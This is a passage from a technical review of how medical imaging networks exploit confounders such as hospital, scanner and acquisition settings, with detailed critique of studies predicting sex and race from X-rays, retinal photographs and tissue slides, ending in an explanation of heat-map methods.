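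For hospitals of any size, let a be the share of group 1 that comes from hospital A, and b the share of group 0 that does. The same reasoning gives

AUROC = (1 + a − b)/2.

The two groups in the example are the same size overall, so balancing them, a common precaution, would change nothing. The problem comes from the link between group and hospital.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this problem in real chest X-rays. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH Clinical Center. In the combined data, about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other X-rays. The formula gives (1 + 0.91 − 0.20)/2, or about 0.86. When Zech and colleagues ranked the test patients by hospital alone, they got 0.861.

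A network could easily have relied on traces of the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained one network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two hospitals. They also trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from both hospitals, and its results depended heavily on how they grouped the test images.

| Test images | AUROC for pneumonia |
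|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (outside data) | 0.815 |

The network does better on the combined images than on either hospital's alone, because the combined figure includes easy pairs of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. The Indiana figure is rough because it is based on only 39 cases of pneumonia.

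Zech and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose. They drew 10,000 patients from each hospital, with a pneumonia rate of 5% in both, and the resulting network did about as well on patients from Indiana as on new patients from the two hospitals. In other versions, they made pneumonia far more common at one hospital than at the other while keeping the overall rate at 5%. The network's score then went up on new patients from the two hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana.

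Tissue slides carry hospital signatures too. Howard and colleagues (2021) studied slides of six cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection to which many American hospitals contributed. Networks could identify which hospital had sent a slide, even after standard corrections for differences in staining. Since hospitals also differ in their patients, a network could use the signature to predict survival, mutations or a patient's ethnicity. Howard and colleagues proposed that no hospital should supply both training and test slides, just as no patient should. Researchers who split this collection only by patient are likely to overestimate what their networks can read from the tissue.

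Even a test within one hospital may not be enough. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and disease rates can differ greatly between the two.

### Matching patients

When many things vary with the attribute, researchers can choose test patients so that the groups are otherwise similar. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this with 23,602 hip X-rays in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. Radiologists routinely look for hip fractures, but the method works the same way for attributes they can't see.

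Badgeley and colleagues' network detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. Other networks, trained on the same kind of image, identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00 and which orders doctors had marked urgent with 0.79. Information about hospital procedure alone predicted fractures better than the image network did, with an AUROC of 0.89. So the researchers retested the same network repeatedly, each time choosing patients without fractures who more closely resembled the fracture patients.

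| What the two groups had in common | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, urgency and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the network did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). It had apparently identified patients who were likely to have a fracture but hardly detected the fractures themselves.

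Matching makes the test harder. A doctor who sees signs of a fracture will order an urgent X-ray, so choosing only unbroken hips with urgent orders leaves the difficult cases. But a reanalysis by Badgeley and colleagues suggests that a network which really detects fractures can still perform well after matching. They tested a hip fracture network by Gale and colleagues, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. This test was less strict, because they had fewer variables to match on.

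Choosing which variables to match on takes more thought when the attribute is hidden. If men have larger eyes than women, matching on eye size removes any real cue that depends on eye size, along with the confounders. Matching on the scanner or the clinic is less likely to remove a real cue, because a person's sex does not change the scanner. Disease is harder to classify, because it may be a confounder that reflects who comes to the clinic, or it may be part of how the sexes differ.

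Researchers can also change the mix of patients in the training data and see how the AUROC changes. Duffy and colleagues (2022) did this with 433,469 heart ultrasound videos from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and 99,909 from Stanford. Their networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.85 and race with 0.63 to 0.71, depending on the group. When they varied how strongly age or sex correlated with race in the training data, the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. Changing the racial mix hardly affected the AUROC for sex, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.83. The networks may therefore have predicted race largely from signs of age or sex, while their prediction of sex looks more robust.

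Confounders can let a network predict traits that have no plausible medical link to the image. Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer, and reached AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.73. This probably worked because eating habits vary with sex, race and region, and a knee X-ray contains information about the patient's sex and the clinic that made the image. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites the result next to a warning that networks can find chance associations in random numbers, and adds that the task should have been impossible for a model with real understanding. But chance associations would not help a network with new patients. The prediction is genuine, though it would be a mistake to look for an effect of diet on the knee.

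### Differences between machines of the same model

Testing within one type of scanner may not rule out the effects of equipment, as Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) show in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. Bender and colleagues compared four machines of the same model, the MSOT Acuity Echo. The machines differed in laser energy and sensor noise, and some had broken or badly timed sensors that left streaks in the image.

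The researchers corrected these faults as well as they could, then trained a network to tell from an image of a person's calf which of two machines had taken it. Its AUROC was 1.0. On a patch of only 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, the AUROC was still 0.98 with several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one. The traces evidently extend across the whole image, so cropping out the streaks would not remove them. However, the two machines were slightly different versions of the same model, which may account for some of the difference between their images.

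To find out when such a signature does harm, Bender and colleagues trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs, using data from 153 patients and 142 healthy volunteers. They varied the correlation φ between machine and disease in the training data, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. (In the two-hospital example, φ is 0.6.) A network trained with φ = −0.5 did well on test data with the same link and got steadily worse as the link weakened and then reversed. A network trained with φ = 0 did equally well on all the test sets.

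Some bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, which could arise by accident in a small study. The difficulty of predicting the disease probably contributed. The AUROC for the disease was only about 0.77, while the machine was very easy to identify, so even a modest correlation between the two made the machine a useful cue.

A strong link between sex and equipment is unlikely in the retinal data, because men and women generally attend the same clinics and are photographed with the same cameras. UK Biobank photographed volunteers' eyes at six centres. Suppose two centres of equal size had 50% and 58% women. A network that recognised only the centre would predict sex with an AUROC of 0.54. For the network to reach the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues reported, one centre would need about 97% women and the other about 3%.

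The Singapore data support the same conclusion. Betzler and colleagues used one camera model throughout, and about 51% of the examinations were of women. For photographs centred on the optic disc, the AUROC was 0.91 among Malay participants, 0.91 among Chinese participants and 0.88 among Indian participants, so ethnic differences can't explain the prediction. Broad age differences can't explain it either, since the network's AUROC, scored per person, was 0.96 for people under 65 and 0.90 for older people. Together with the London result for eyes without foveal disease and Delavari and colleagues' exclusion of diseased eyes, these results make a fairly strong case that the signal for sex comes from the eye. Make-up is harder to exclude, because some women would be wearing it at every clinic.

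### Auditing a dataset before training

The tests so far require somebody to suspect a particular confounder. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that systematically gives every recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. Detectability measures how well a program can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. For example, a network can use the scanner to predict the label only if the scanner leaves a trace in the image and is related to the label.

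Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with the label "malignant" or "benign".

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

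The riskiest attributes are image height, image width and year, which are unrelated to the patient and probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. Drenkow and colleagues resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, but the original size was still detectable. Saleknia and Sabokrou found similarly for photographs from the web. Drenkow and colleagues estimate that a network relying fully on one of these attributes could lose about 0.2 in AUROC on data where the attribute is not linked to the label.

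Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, explained the danger in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) with the example of a cancer clinic that often photographs lesions next to a ruler. A network trained on images from both this clinic and a general clinic may learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. "We have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction," Unberath said.

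The tool's main limit is that it can only assess recorded attributes. If no column in the dataset records whether a ruler is present, the audit will miss the ruler unless a recorded attribute, such as the clinic, varies with it. A high score shows only that a shortcut is available, not that a particular network uses it. To study hidden attributes such as sex or race, researchers could run the same audit with one of them as the label and see which scanners, sites or years score highest.

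### Diagnosis as a confounder in 1.3 million tissue slides

The study of tissue slides by Chen and colleagues is by far the largest test of whether diagnosis explains a hidden attribute. It covers 1,302,440 slides, all with the standard pink and purple stain, from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The team's previously trained network turned each small tile of a slide into 384 numbers, and a second network learned how much weight to give each tile when predicting sex, age group or self-reported race. The team trained separate networks for each of 25 organs, but left out the six organs, such as the prostate and the uterus, where predicting sex would be trivial or nearly so.

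The AUROCs for the three attributes varied widely around their averages, depending on the organ. Sex was most predictable in the stomach (0.970) and least predictable in the pancreas (0.594). Age was most predictable in the breast (0.882) and race in the skin (0.793). The pancreas had the lowest AUROC for all three attributes, but it also had the fewest cases (925), so its tissue may hold more information than the networks could learn.

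Mount Sinai stains and scans its slides centrally, which should reduce differences in equipment. For sex and race, the team kept all of each patient's slides in either the training set or the test set. For age, they split by case because a patient's age changes between visits, so some patients had slides in both sets. Patients averaged 1.27 cases each, so this can have affected only a minority of them.

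The predictions could still depend on diagnosis. Fibroadenomas, which are benign breast lumps, are more common in young women. Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract the diagnosis from each pathology report, converted the text into a list of numbers, and had a program group similar diagnoses into clusters. They then computed the AUROC within each cluster. On average, it fell by only 0.010 for sex, 0.022 for age and 0.012 for race.

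They also retrained the networks in three other ways. The first gave each demographic group equal weight. The second, grouped training, made each training example a set of cases, one from each demographic group. The third did the same but drew all the cases in a set from the same diagnosis cluster, so that the networks could not use the diagnosis to tell them apart.

| Training regime | Sex | Age group | Race |
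|---|---|---|---|
| Cases as they occur | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Equal weight for each demographic group | 0.822 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
| Grouped, any diagnosis | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.607 |
| Grouped, same diagnosis cluster | 0.697 | 0.653 | 0.594 |

Nearly all of the drop in the AUROC for sex between the second row and the last, from 0.822 to 0.697, comes from grouped training rather than the restriction on diagnosis. The AUROC is already down to 0.702 in the third row, where diagnosis plays no role. Grouped training changes how the network learns by combining the losses of several cases before each adjustment of the weights, and it also uses fewer cases. For the colon and rectum, the study's rules imply about 24,000 cases in each pass of balanced training and 2,048 in each pass of grouped training. The AUROC for sex in that organ fell from 0.962 to 0.727 under grouped training and was 0.728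 after the restriction on diagnosis was added.

The only comparison between regimes that isolates diagnosis is the one between the last two rows, because both use grouped training. These rows differ by 0.005 for sex, 0.017 for age and 0.013 for race. Chen and colleagues point out that even this comparison is imperfect, since the two regimes may not have used exactly the same cases equally often. Both grouped networks are also much weaker than the original ones, and holding the diagnosis constant can't remove a cue that they never learned. The AUROCs within clusters avoid this problem because they measure the original, stronger networks directly, and they also show a small effect.

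In some organs, diagnosis matters more. The AUROC for sex in lymph nodes fell from 0.960 to 0.927 within clusters, the largest drop for sex in any organ. The link between sex and diagnosis was also strongest there, probably because surgeons remove many lymph nodes during operations for breast cancer, which is rare in men. For age in the liver, the AUROC fell from 0.669 to 0.604, a loss of more than a third of its margin above chance.

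However, the clusters are coarse. Ten cover all 46,145 breast cases, so patients in one cluster can differ in disease type, stage, treatment, and the reason for taking the sample. Small effects within clusters make it unlikely that broad diagnosis explains most of the signal, but finer differences between patients could still contribute. Chen and colleagues did not test the networks on slides from another health system, so it is unclear how much of the signal depends on Mount Sinai's patients and practices.

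The team used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to search the medical literature for what the networks might be detecting in three of the stronger results. Its proposed explanations for the prediction of sex from stomach tissue were differences in the types of stomach cancer and in how the stomach lining responds to infection with *Helicobacter pylori*. For age from breast tissue, the proposed explanation was the gradual shrinking of the milk-producing lobules. For race from skin tissue, the proposed explanations were pigment in the outer layer, but also differences in which parts of the body doctors sample and which patients they biopsy.

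These are hypotheses drawn from other studies, often of different patients and with different methods. The same model then checked whether the cited papers supported its claims, and none of the researchers verified this independently. Some papers reported contrary evidence, including one that found no significant sex difference in the wasting of the stomach lining after treatment for *Helicobacter*. Nobody has yet measured the proposed features in the Mount Sinai slides or tested whether the predictions depend on them.

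## Removing information from the image: the case of race in X-rays

A prediction that survives these checks still needs an explanation. Researchers can look for one by ablation, or removing something from the images, such as fine detail or the area around the lungs. In the fullest example, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tried many ways to make the prediction of race from chest X-rays fail.

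In this study, "race" means the race that patients reported. Gichoya and colleagues define it as "a social, political, and legal construct" that depends on how people identify themselves and how others see them. They also note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Features of an X-ray can still correlate with a social category. Some may reflect ancestry, and others people's work, illnesses and medical care, or the hospital department that took the X-ray. Chen and colleagues call self-reported race an imperfect proxy for genetic ancestry that also captures social and environmental factors. There may therefore be no single feature to find, and a successful prediction does not show that race is a biological category.

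### How well the networks predicted race

The main data were about 680,000 chest X-rays of 209,000 patients, in three collections. MIMIC-CXR comes from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and the third collection from Emory University in Atlanta. Black people made up 17% of the patients in Boston, 5% at Stanford and 47% at Emory. The researchers trained a network on each collection to tell Asian, Black and White patients apart, and tested it on new patients from all three. They left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded them differently, and groups such as Native Americans because they had too few patients.

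The table gives the AUROC for telling Black patients from the other two groups.

| Trained on | Tested on Boston | Tested on Stanford | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| Stanford | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

The networks perform almost as well on X-rays from other hospitals. The weakest external result, 0.914, was for Asian patients at Emory. These results are much stronger external validation than any reported for predicting sex from the retina. But all three collections are American, so a pattern of care common to American hospitals could have helped the networks on all of them.

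Models could also predict race from other kinds of images, in tests that compared only Black and White patients. The AUROC was 0.96 for chest CT scans (0.87 and 0.90 on scans from elsewhere), 0.81 for mammograms, and about 0.9 for X-rays of the neck and of children's hands.

An earlier study, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020), reported near-perfect prediction of sex but an AUROC of only 0.66 for race. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the AUROC for race was lower than theirs because of the training method. The earlier network was first trained on X-rays from Boston and Stanford, and only its final layers were then trained on the X-rays used for the race task. A simpler explanation may be that the study had X-rays of only 1,296 patients for this task. The confidence interval for the AUROC is wide, from 0.54 to 0.79.

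Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether radiologists could identify race from the same X-rays. They base the claim that radiologists cannot on what they call a widely held but tacit belief in the profession. This is weaker evidence than there is for sex in retinal images, where human readers were tested.

### Testing the obvious explanations

Before altering any images, the researchers tested whether facts in the patients' records could account for the prediction. They gave these facts to simple programs without the images.

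| What the program received | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels, Boston | up to 0.61 |
| Disease labels, Stanford | up to 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together, Emory | up to 0.65 |

All of these AUROCs are far below the results from images, including the 0.81 for mammograms. Even the combination in the last row explains little. For independent cues, the squares of the separations add. An AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a separation of 0.545, and 0.95 to 2.33, so it would take about 18 independent sets of facts, each with an AUROC of 0.65, to reach 0.95.

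However, patient records can be a poor measure of what an X-ray shows. Body-mass index is a single number that doesn't record where a person's fat and muscle are, which an X-ray does show. The disease labels are fourteen yes-or-no entries that don't record severity. A low AUROC for predicting race from body-mass index therefore doesn't rule out that the network uses body build.

Gichoya and colleagues also held some of these factors roughly constant, which is a better test. Within groups of patients with similar body-mass index, the AUROC at Emory stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. Among Boston X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, it was 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.95 for Black patients and 0.94 for White patients. These values are about the same as for all X-rays, so visible disease can't be necessary for the prediction.

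When the researchers trained a network on Boston data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUROC was lower, at 0.75. Given the result for normal X-rays, the drop seems more likely to come from a loss of data than from the role of disease. Equalising the distribution usually means discarding many X-rays, and a network does worse with fewer examples.

Race was no easier to predict in older patients. In the preprint of the study, Banerjee and colleagues report AUROCs for Black patients of 0.95 in the youngest group (up to age 20) and 0.93 in the oldest (over 80), though the youngest group was small. This result and the one for children's hands are evidence that the models do not rely on the cumulative effects of discrimination and poor living conditions on the body. The models could still rely on differences that are present early in life, whatever their origin.

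### Information that is available and information that a network uses

Altering the images themselves can answer two questions, depending on which network sees the altered images.

Training a new network on the altered images, as Zeng and colleagues did with the web photographs, shows whether the remaining information is enough to predict race. The new network's AUROC is a minimum for how well this can be done, because a better network or more data might improve it. But the result is little evidence of what the original network used. For example, a new network trained on X-rays with the bones removed might learn to use body fat and do as well as the original, even if the original relied entirely on the brightness of the bones.

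To find out what the original network relies on, researchers have to give it the altered images without retraining it. If its AUROC falls, it may have depended on what they removed, or it may just do badly on a kind of image that wasn't in its training data. A network trained only on whole X-rays can respond unpredictably to one with a black rectangle in the middle, even if the rectangle covers nothing important.

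Both kinds of test can mislead when cues duplicate one another. If the same information is available from the shoulders, the ribs and the lungs, removing any one of them changes little. Each test on its own then suggests that the removed part did not matter, even though all three may matter.

### New networks trained on altered X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues trained new networks on X-rays with less bone, with a restricted level of detail, at lower resolution, and with only part of the picture.

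Bone density might reveal race in X-rays, because earlier studies had found a higher average bone density in Black than in White Americans. Dense bone appears bright on an X-ray, so the researchers reduced every pixel above 60% of full brightness to 60%. The AUROC for Black patients was still 0.96 in Boston and 0.945 at Stanford. The researchers note that they could not check how much bone remained visible. Clipping the brightest pixels flattens the densest areas but can leave the outlines of bones, and it doesn't change bone that was darker than the cutoff. The test shows that race can be predicted without the brightness of the densest areas, but it doesn't rule out the use of other information from the skeleton.

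The researchers used frequency filters to separate coarse structure from fine detail. Any picture can be written as a sum of waves of light and dark. Broad waves, which repeat only a few times across the picture, give the overall shape of the chest, and fine waves give edges and texture. A low-pass filter deletes the fine waves and leaves a blurred picture, while a high-pass filter deletes the broad ones and leaves faint edges and grain.

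Both filters had to be extreme before they removed the signal. With low-pass filtering, the AUROC fell substantially only at a cutoff of about 10, which removes any detail finer than waves that repeat about ten times across the picture. With high-pass filtering, the AUROC stayed high up to a cutoff of 100, by which point the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays.

Banerjee and colleagues also report results from keeping or deleting a single band of waves. These results are AUROCs for telling White patients from the others, and larger band numbers mean finer waves. The same type of network reached 0.94 on unaltered X-rays.

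| Band | Only this band kept | Only this band deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25–50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50–75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75–100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100–125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125–150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The middle column shows that each of these bands is informative, although the right-hand column alone might suggest that none of them matters. Even after the researchers deleted everything from 10 to 150 at once, the AUROC was 0.82, because the broadest and finest waves remained.

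Shrinking the X-rays had a larger effect. For Black patients, the AUROC was 0.98 at 512 by 512 pixels, 0.96 at 160 by 160, 0.88 at 60 by 60, 0.72 at 16 by 16, and still 0.63 at 4 by 4. An image that small has only sixteen grey pixels, so some of the signal must lie in the brightness of large areas, though most of it requires more detail.

To locate the signal, the researchers cut each X-ray into a grid of nine patches. When they blacked out one patch and trained a network on the other eight, the AUROC for White patients was 0.90 or 0.91, whichever patch was missing. Then they kept only one patch and enlarged it to full size.

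| Patch kept | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues write that in most cases one patch was almost as good as the whole image. This fairly describes the top row, but not the other six patches. The top row shows the shoulders, the collarbones and the base of the neck. Hospitals also often put lettering there, which was one reason for the test. But lettering is unlikely to be the main cue, because it usually sits in a corner and the top centre patch did at least as well as the corners.

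Much of the information in one patch must also be present in others. If the nine patches held independent cues, adding up their squared separations would give a combined AUROC above 0.99, but the whole image gave only about 0.94 with this type of network. The overlap could come from a property of the body that affects the whole chest, such as the thickness of the tissue under the skin, or from the exposure of the X-ray or its later processing. The machine signature in Bender and colleagues' photoacoustic images was similarly widespread. The weak result for the bottom centre patch counts slightly against exposure or processing, because their traces should appear everywhere, but they may be hard to detect in an area that is almost uniformly bright.

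### The original network tested on altered X-rays

In other experiments, the researchers trained the network on ordinary Boston X-rays and altered only the test images.

| What the network received | AUROC across the three groups |
|---|---|
| Unaltered X-rays | 0.93–0.94 |
| Added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| Lungs removed | 0.85–0.87 |
| Only the lungs kept | 0.68–0.74 |
| Region highlighted by the heat map covered | at least 0.67 |

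The figures for the unaltered X-rays and for the lungs come from the preprint, and the others come from the published article. For the last row, the preprint reported a much smaller drop, with an AUROC above 0.86, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

All of these alterations reduced the network's performance more than most of the filters and missing patches did. The original network did badly on blurred X-rays, for example, whereas new networks trained on low-pass filtered X-rays kept a high AUROC until the images were visibly degraded. If the blur was no stronger than those filters, the original network relied on fine detail it didn't need. But part of the drop may have occurred because blurred images were unfamiliar to the network, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

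The lung experiment has the same weakness. The network did better without the lungs than with the lungs alone, which agrees with the good results for the shoulders and neck. But an X-ray showing only the lungs on a blank background looks less like the training images than one with the lungs cut out. Cutting out the lungs also leaves their outline visible. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) adds that this kind of masking creates abrupt edges, which a network trained on masked images may learn to use as shortcuts.

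The network predicted race about equally well from CT slices at the top, middle and bottom of the chest. Five radiologists who examined heat maps of its predictions found no consistent pattern. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature responsible for the prediction by its location in the image, by its spatial frequency, or among the usual confounders. They doubted that anyone could remove racial information from X-rays while keeping them useful, although later researchers have reduced it somewhat by cropping the images and randomly distorting them during training.

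If many cues overlap, we should expect that removing information from the image will fail to isolate a feature, so this result does not show that the features cannot be described. The method can succeed when a signal is more concentrated. In their earlier work on skin biopsies, Chen and colleagues used ablation to find that the epidermis, the outer layer of the skin, was one source of the signal for self-reported race.

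### Predicting race from grey levels alone

The sixteen-pixel result suggests that overall brightness contains part of the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) took this idea further in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*. They discarded each picture and kept only the percentage of its pixels at each shade of grey from 1 to 255. These percentages show how much of the image is dark or bright, but not where. They used 298,827 X-rays from MIMIC and from university hospitals in Indiana, Atlanta and Minnesota. The AUROCs below are for methods based on decision trees, which usually did better than small neural networks.

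| X-rays | Black or White | Black or any other group |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (Boston) | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Indiana | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Minnesota | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| The three university centres together | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| All X-rays together | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The mix of greys in an X-ray contains some information about self-reported race. On average, X-rays of Black patients had more pixels in a range of dark greys that Burns and colleagues associate with background, skin, muscle and parts of the lungs, and fewer in a range of light greys they associate with bone and some organs. The link between shade and tissue is loose, because an X-ray superimposes everything the beam passes through. The researchers acknowledge that the pixel counts also still reflect body build.

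The best figure, 0.77, may be inflated because it comes from pooling hospitals with different mixes of patients. About 18% of the MIMIC X-rays were of Black patients, compared with 40% of the rest. A program that recognised only whether an X-ray came from MIMIC would predict race with an AUROC of about 0.63, according to the formula for two hospitals.

The decision trees' AUROC may also be a mistake. Burns and colleagues report it alongside an accuracy of 68.5%, but about 75% of the pooled X-rays were of patients who were not Black, so always answering "other" would have been more accurate. Their neural network had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUROC of 0.68 on the same task. If the two numbers for the decision trees were swapped, their true AUROC is about 0.69, close to the neural network's.

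The results from single centres, which range from 0.60 to 0.74, are a better guide. Burns and colleagues also tried using only X-rays from one model of machine, all taken at the same tube voltage. On these, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.75 for telling Black patients from everyone else. When they also restricted the exposure, the AUROC fell to 0.40, worse than guessing. Having fewer images can't explain so large a drop, so the training was probably unstable, and the 0.75 is weak evidence too.

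Networks that received the whole images from this machine reached 0.99, so grey levels alone fall far short of explaining the prediction. Grey levels are also not necessary for it, because Gichoya and colleagues' networks could still predict race after high-pass filtering had removed an X-ray's overall brightness and its broad areas of light and dark. Burns and colleagues leave open whether a network trained on ordinary X-rays uses the mix of greys at all.

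### How the X-ray was taken

If American hospitals X-ray Black, Asian and White patients in slightly different ways on average, a network could learn these differences instead of anything in the body. Gichoya and colleagues considered this unlikely. Their networks could still predict race at other hospitals, and when trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. They also argue that all patients in the Boston and Stanford collections went through the same process, "presumably independently of race".

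William Lotter challenged that presumption in a 2024 *Nature Communications* article, whose title states that acquisition parameters influence the recognition of race in chest X-rays. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Lotter identified technical settings such as the view position as major contributors. The view depends on the patient's condition. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, and the beam enters through the back. For patients too ill to leave bed, staff bring a portable machine, and the beam enters through the chest, which makes the heart look larger. If one racial group arrives sicker, or more often through the emergency department, the view will be correlated with race.

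The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because even on one machine at one hospital, staff choose the view and some of the settings for each patient.

View position can't explain the whole prediction. Suppose 70% of the X-rays of one group and 50% of those of another come from bedside machines. A network that recognised only the view would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.60. To reach 0.97, almost every patient in one group would need one view and almost every patient in the other group a different one. Several settings together could predict race better than the view alone, because weak cues add up.

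Burns and colleagues' whole-image tests suggest that acquisition settings may be one of several sources of the signal, but are probably not the main one. The X-rays all came from one model of mobile bedside machine, the Carestream DRX-Revolution, so most of the patients were probably X-rayed in the same view. The AUROC for race was 0.99, and it did not change when the researchers fixed the voltage and restricted the exposure. That leaves fewer technical explanations, including how tightly the staff framed the chest, how the software processed the image, and which hospital or ward the machine was in.

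A more recent paper, *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), attributes the prediction mostly to such non-biological factors. The researchers built a system of AI models that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. One part proposes differences based on small samples from each set, and another scores each proposal against all the images. The researchers trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays of White, Asian and Black patients, then used their system to compare X-rays of the White and Asian patients for whom the classifier was more than 95% confident.

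The differences it listed for White patients included the positions of breathing tubes and of ports for delivering drugs into a vein, and findings such as a large hiatal hernia. For Asian patients, it listed mostly normal findings. Shen and colleagues conclude that predictions of race are "largely driven by non-biological confounders".

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The system looks for differences that a radiologist might mention in a report, so it would probably miss faint differences in texture or tissue. When the researchers tested it on pairs of image sets with a known difference, its top answer was right 47% of the time, and 23% of the time on the hardest pairs. Their classifier was also right only about 75% of the time, so it may have missed much of the signal that Gichoya and colleagues' networks detected.

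The earlier results also suggest that the proposed cues are too weak to explain how well race can be predicted. One of the fourteen disease labels in the Boston data records whether tubes or other devices are visible, and predicting race from all the labels together gave an AUROC of at most 0.61. The devices' exact positions could reveal more than the label does. Normal findings can hardly be the main cue, because race is just as predictable among X-rays that are all normal. Shen and colleagues did not cover up the tubes and ports to test whether their classifier's predictions changed.

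## Heat maps and what they leave unexplained

Heat maps showed no consistent pattern when networks predicted race from X-rays, but for sex in retinal photographs they mostly highlight the optic disc, the vessels and the macula. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) note in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* that most explanations in medical imaging are, like these maps, made after training. But a map that highlights a region doesn't identify which feature there the network uses, and some maps depend surprisingly little on what the network has learned.

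### How to compute a heat map

Let S be the network's score for a class such as "male". A gradient map gives each pixel x the value ∂S/∂x, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation resembles a training step, except that the program takes the derivative with respect to the pixels and does not update the weights.

Grad-CAM starts from the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a set of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. For every feature map Aᵏ, the program computes the gradient of S with respect to each cell and averages these gradients into a single weight, αₖ. It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero:

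map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the image. In the type of network that Delavari and colleagues used, the grid has only 14 by 14 cells, so the map is blurry.

A program can make an occlusion map without gradients by covering each part of the image in turn and recording how far the score falls.

In a simple example, a picture has four pixels and a network has two feature maps, A and B. A records how far each pixel's brightness is above 0.5, and B how far it is below. To get the score for "male", the network doubles the sum of A and subtracts the sum of B. For brightnesses of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, A is (0.4, 0, 0.1, 0), B is (0, 0.3, 0, 0.4), and the score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.3.

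Brightening a bright pixel raises A, so that pixel's gradient is 2. Brightening a dark pixel lowers B, so that pixel's gradient is 1. Grad-CAM weights A by 2 and B by −1. The bright pixel therefore gets 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the dark pixel gets −0.3, which Grad-CAM sets to zero.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gradient map | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
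| Grad-CAM | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Occlusion, covering with mid-grey (0.5) | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Occlusion, covering with black (0) | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

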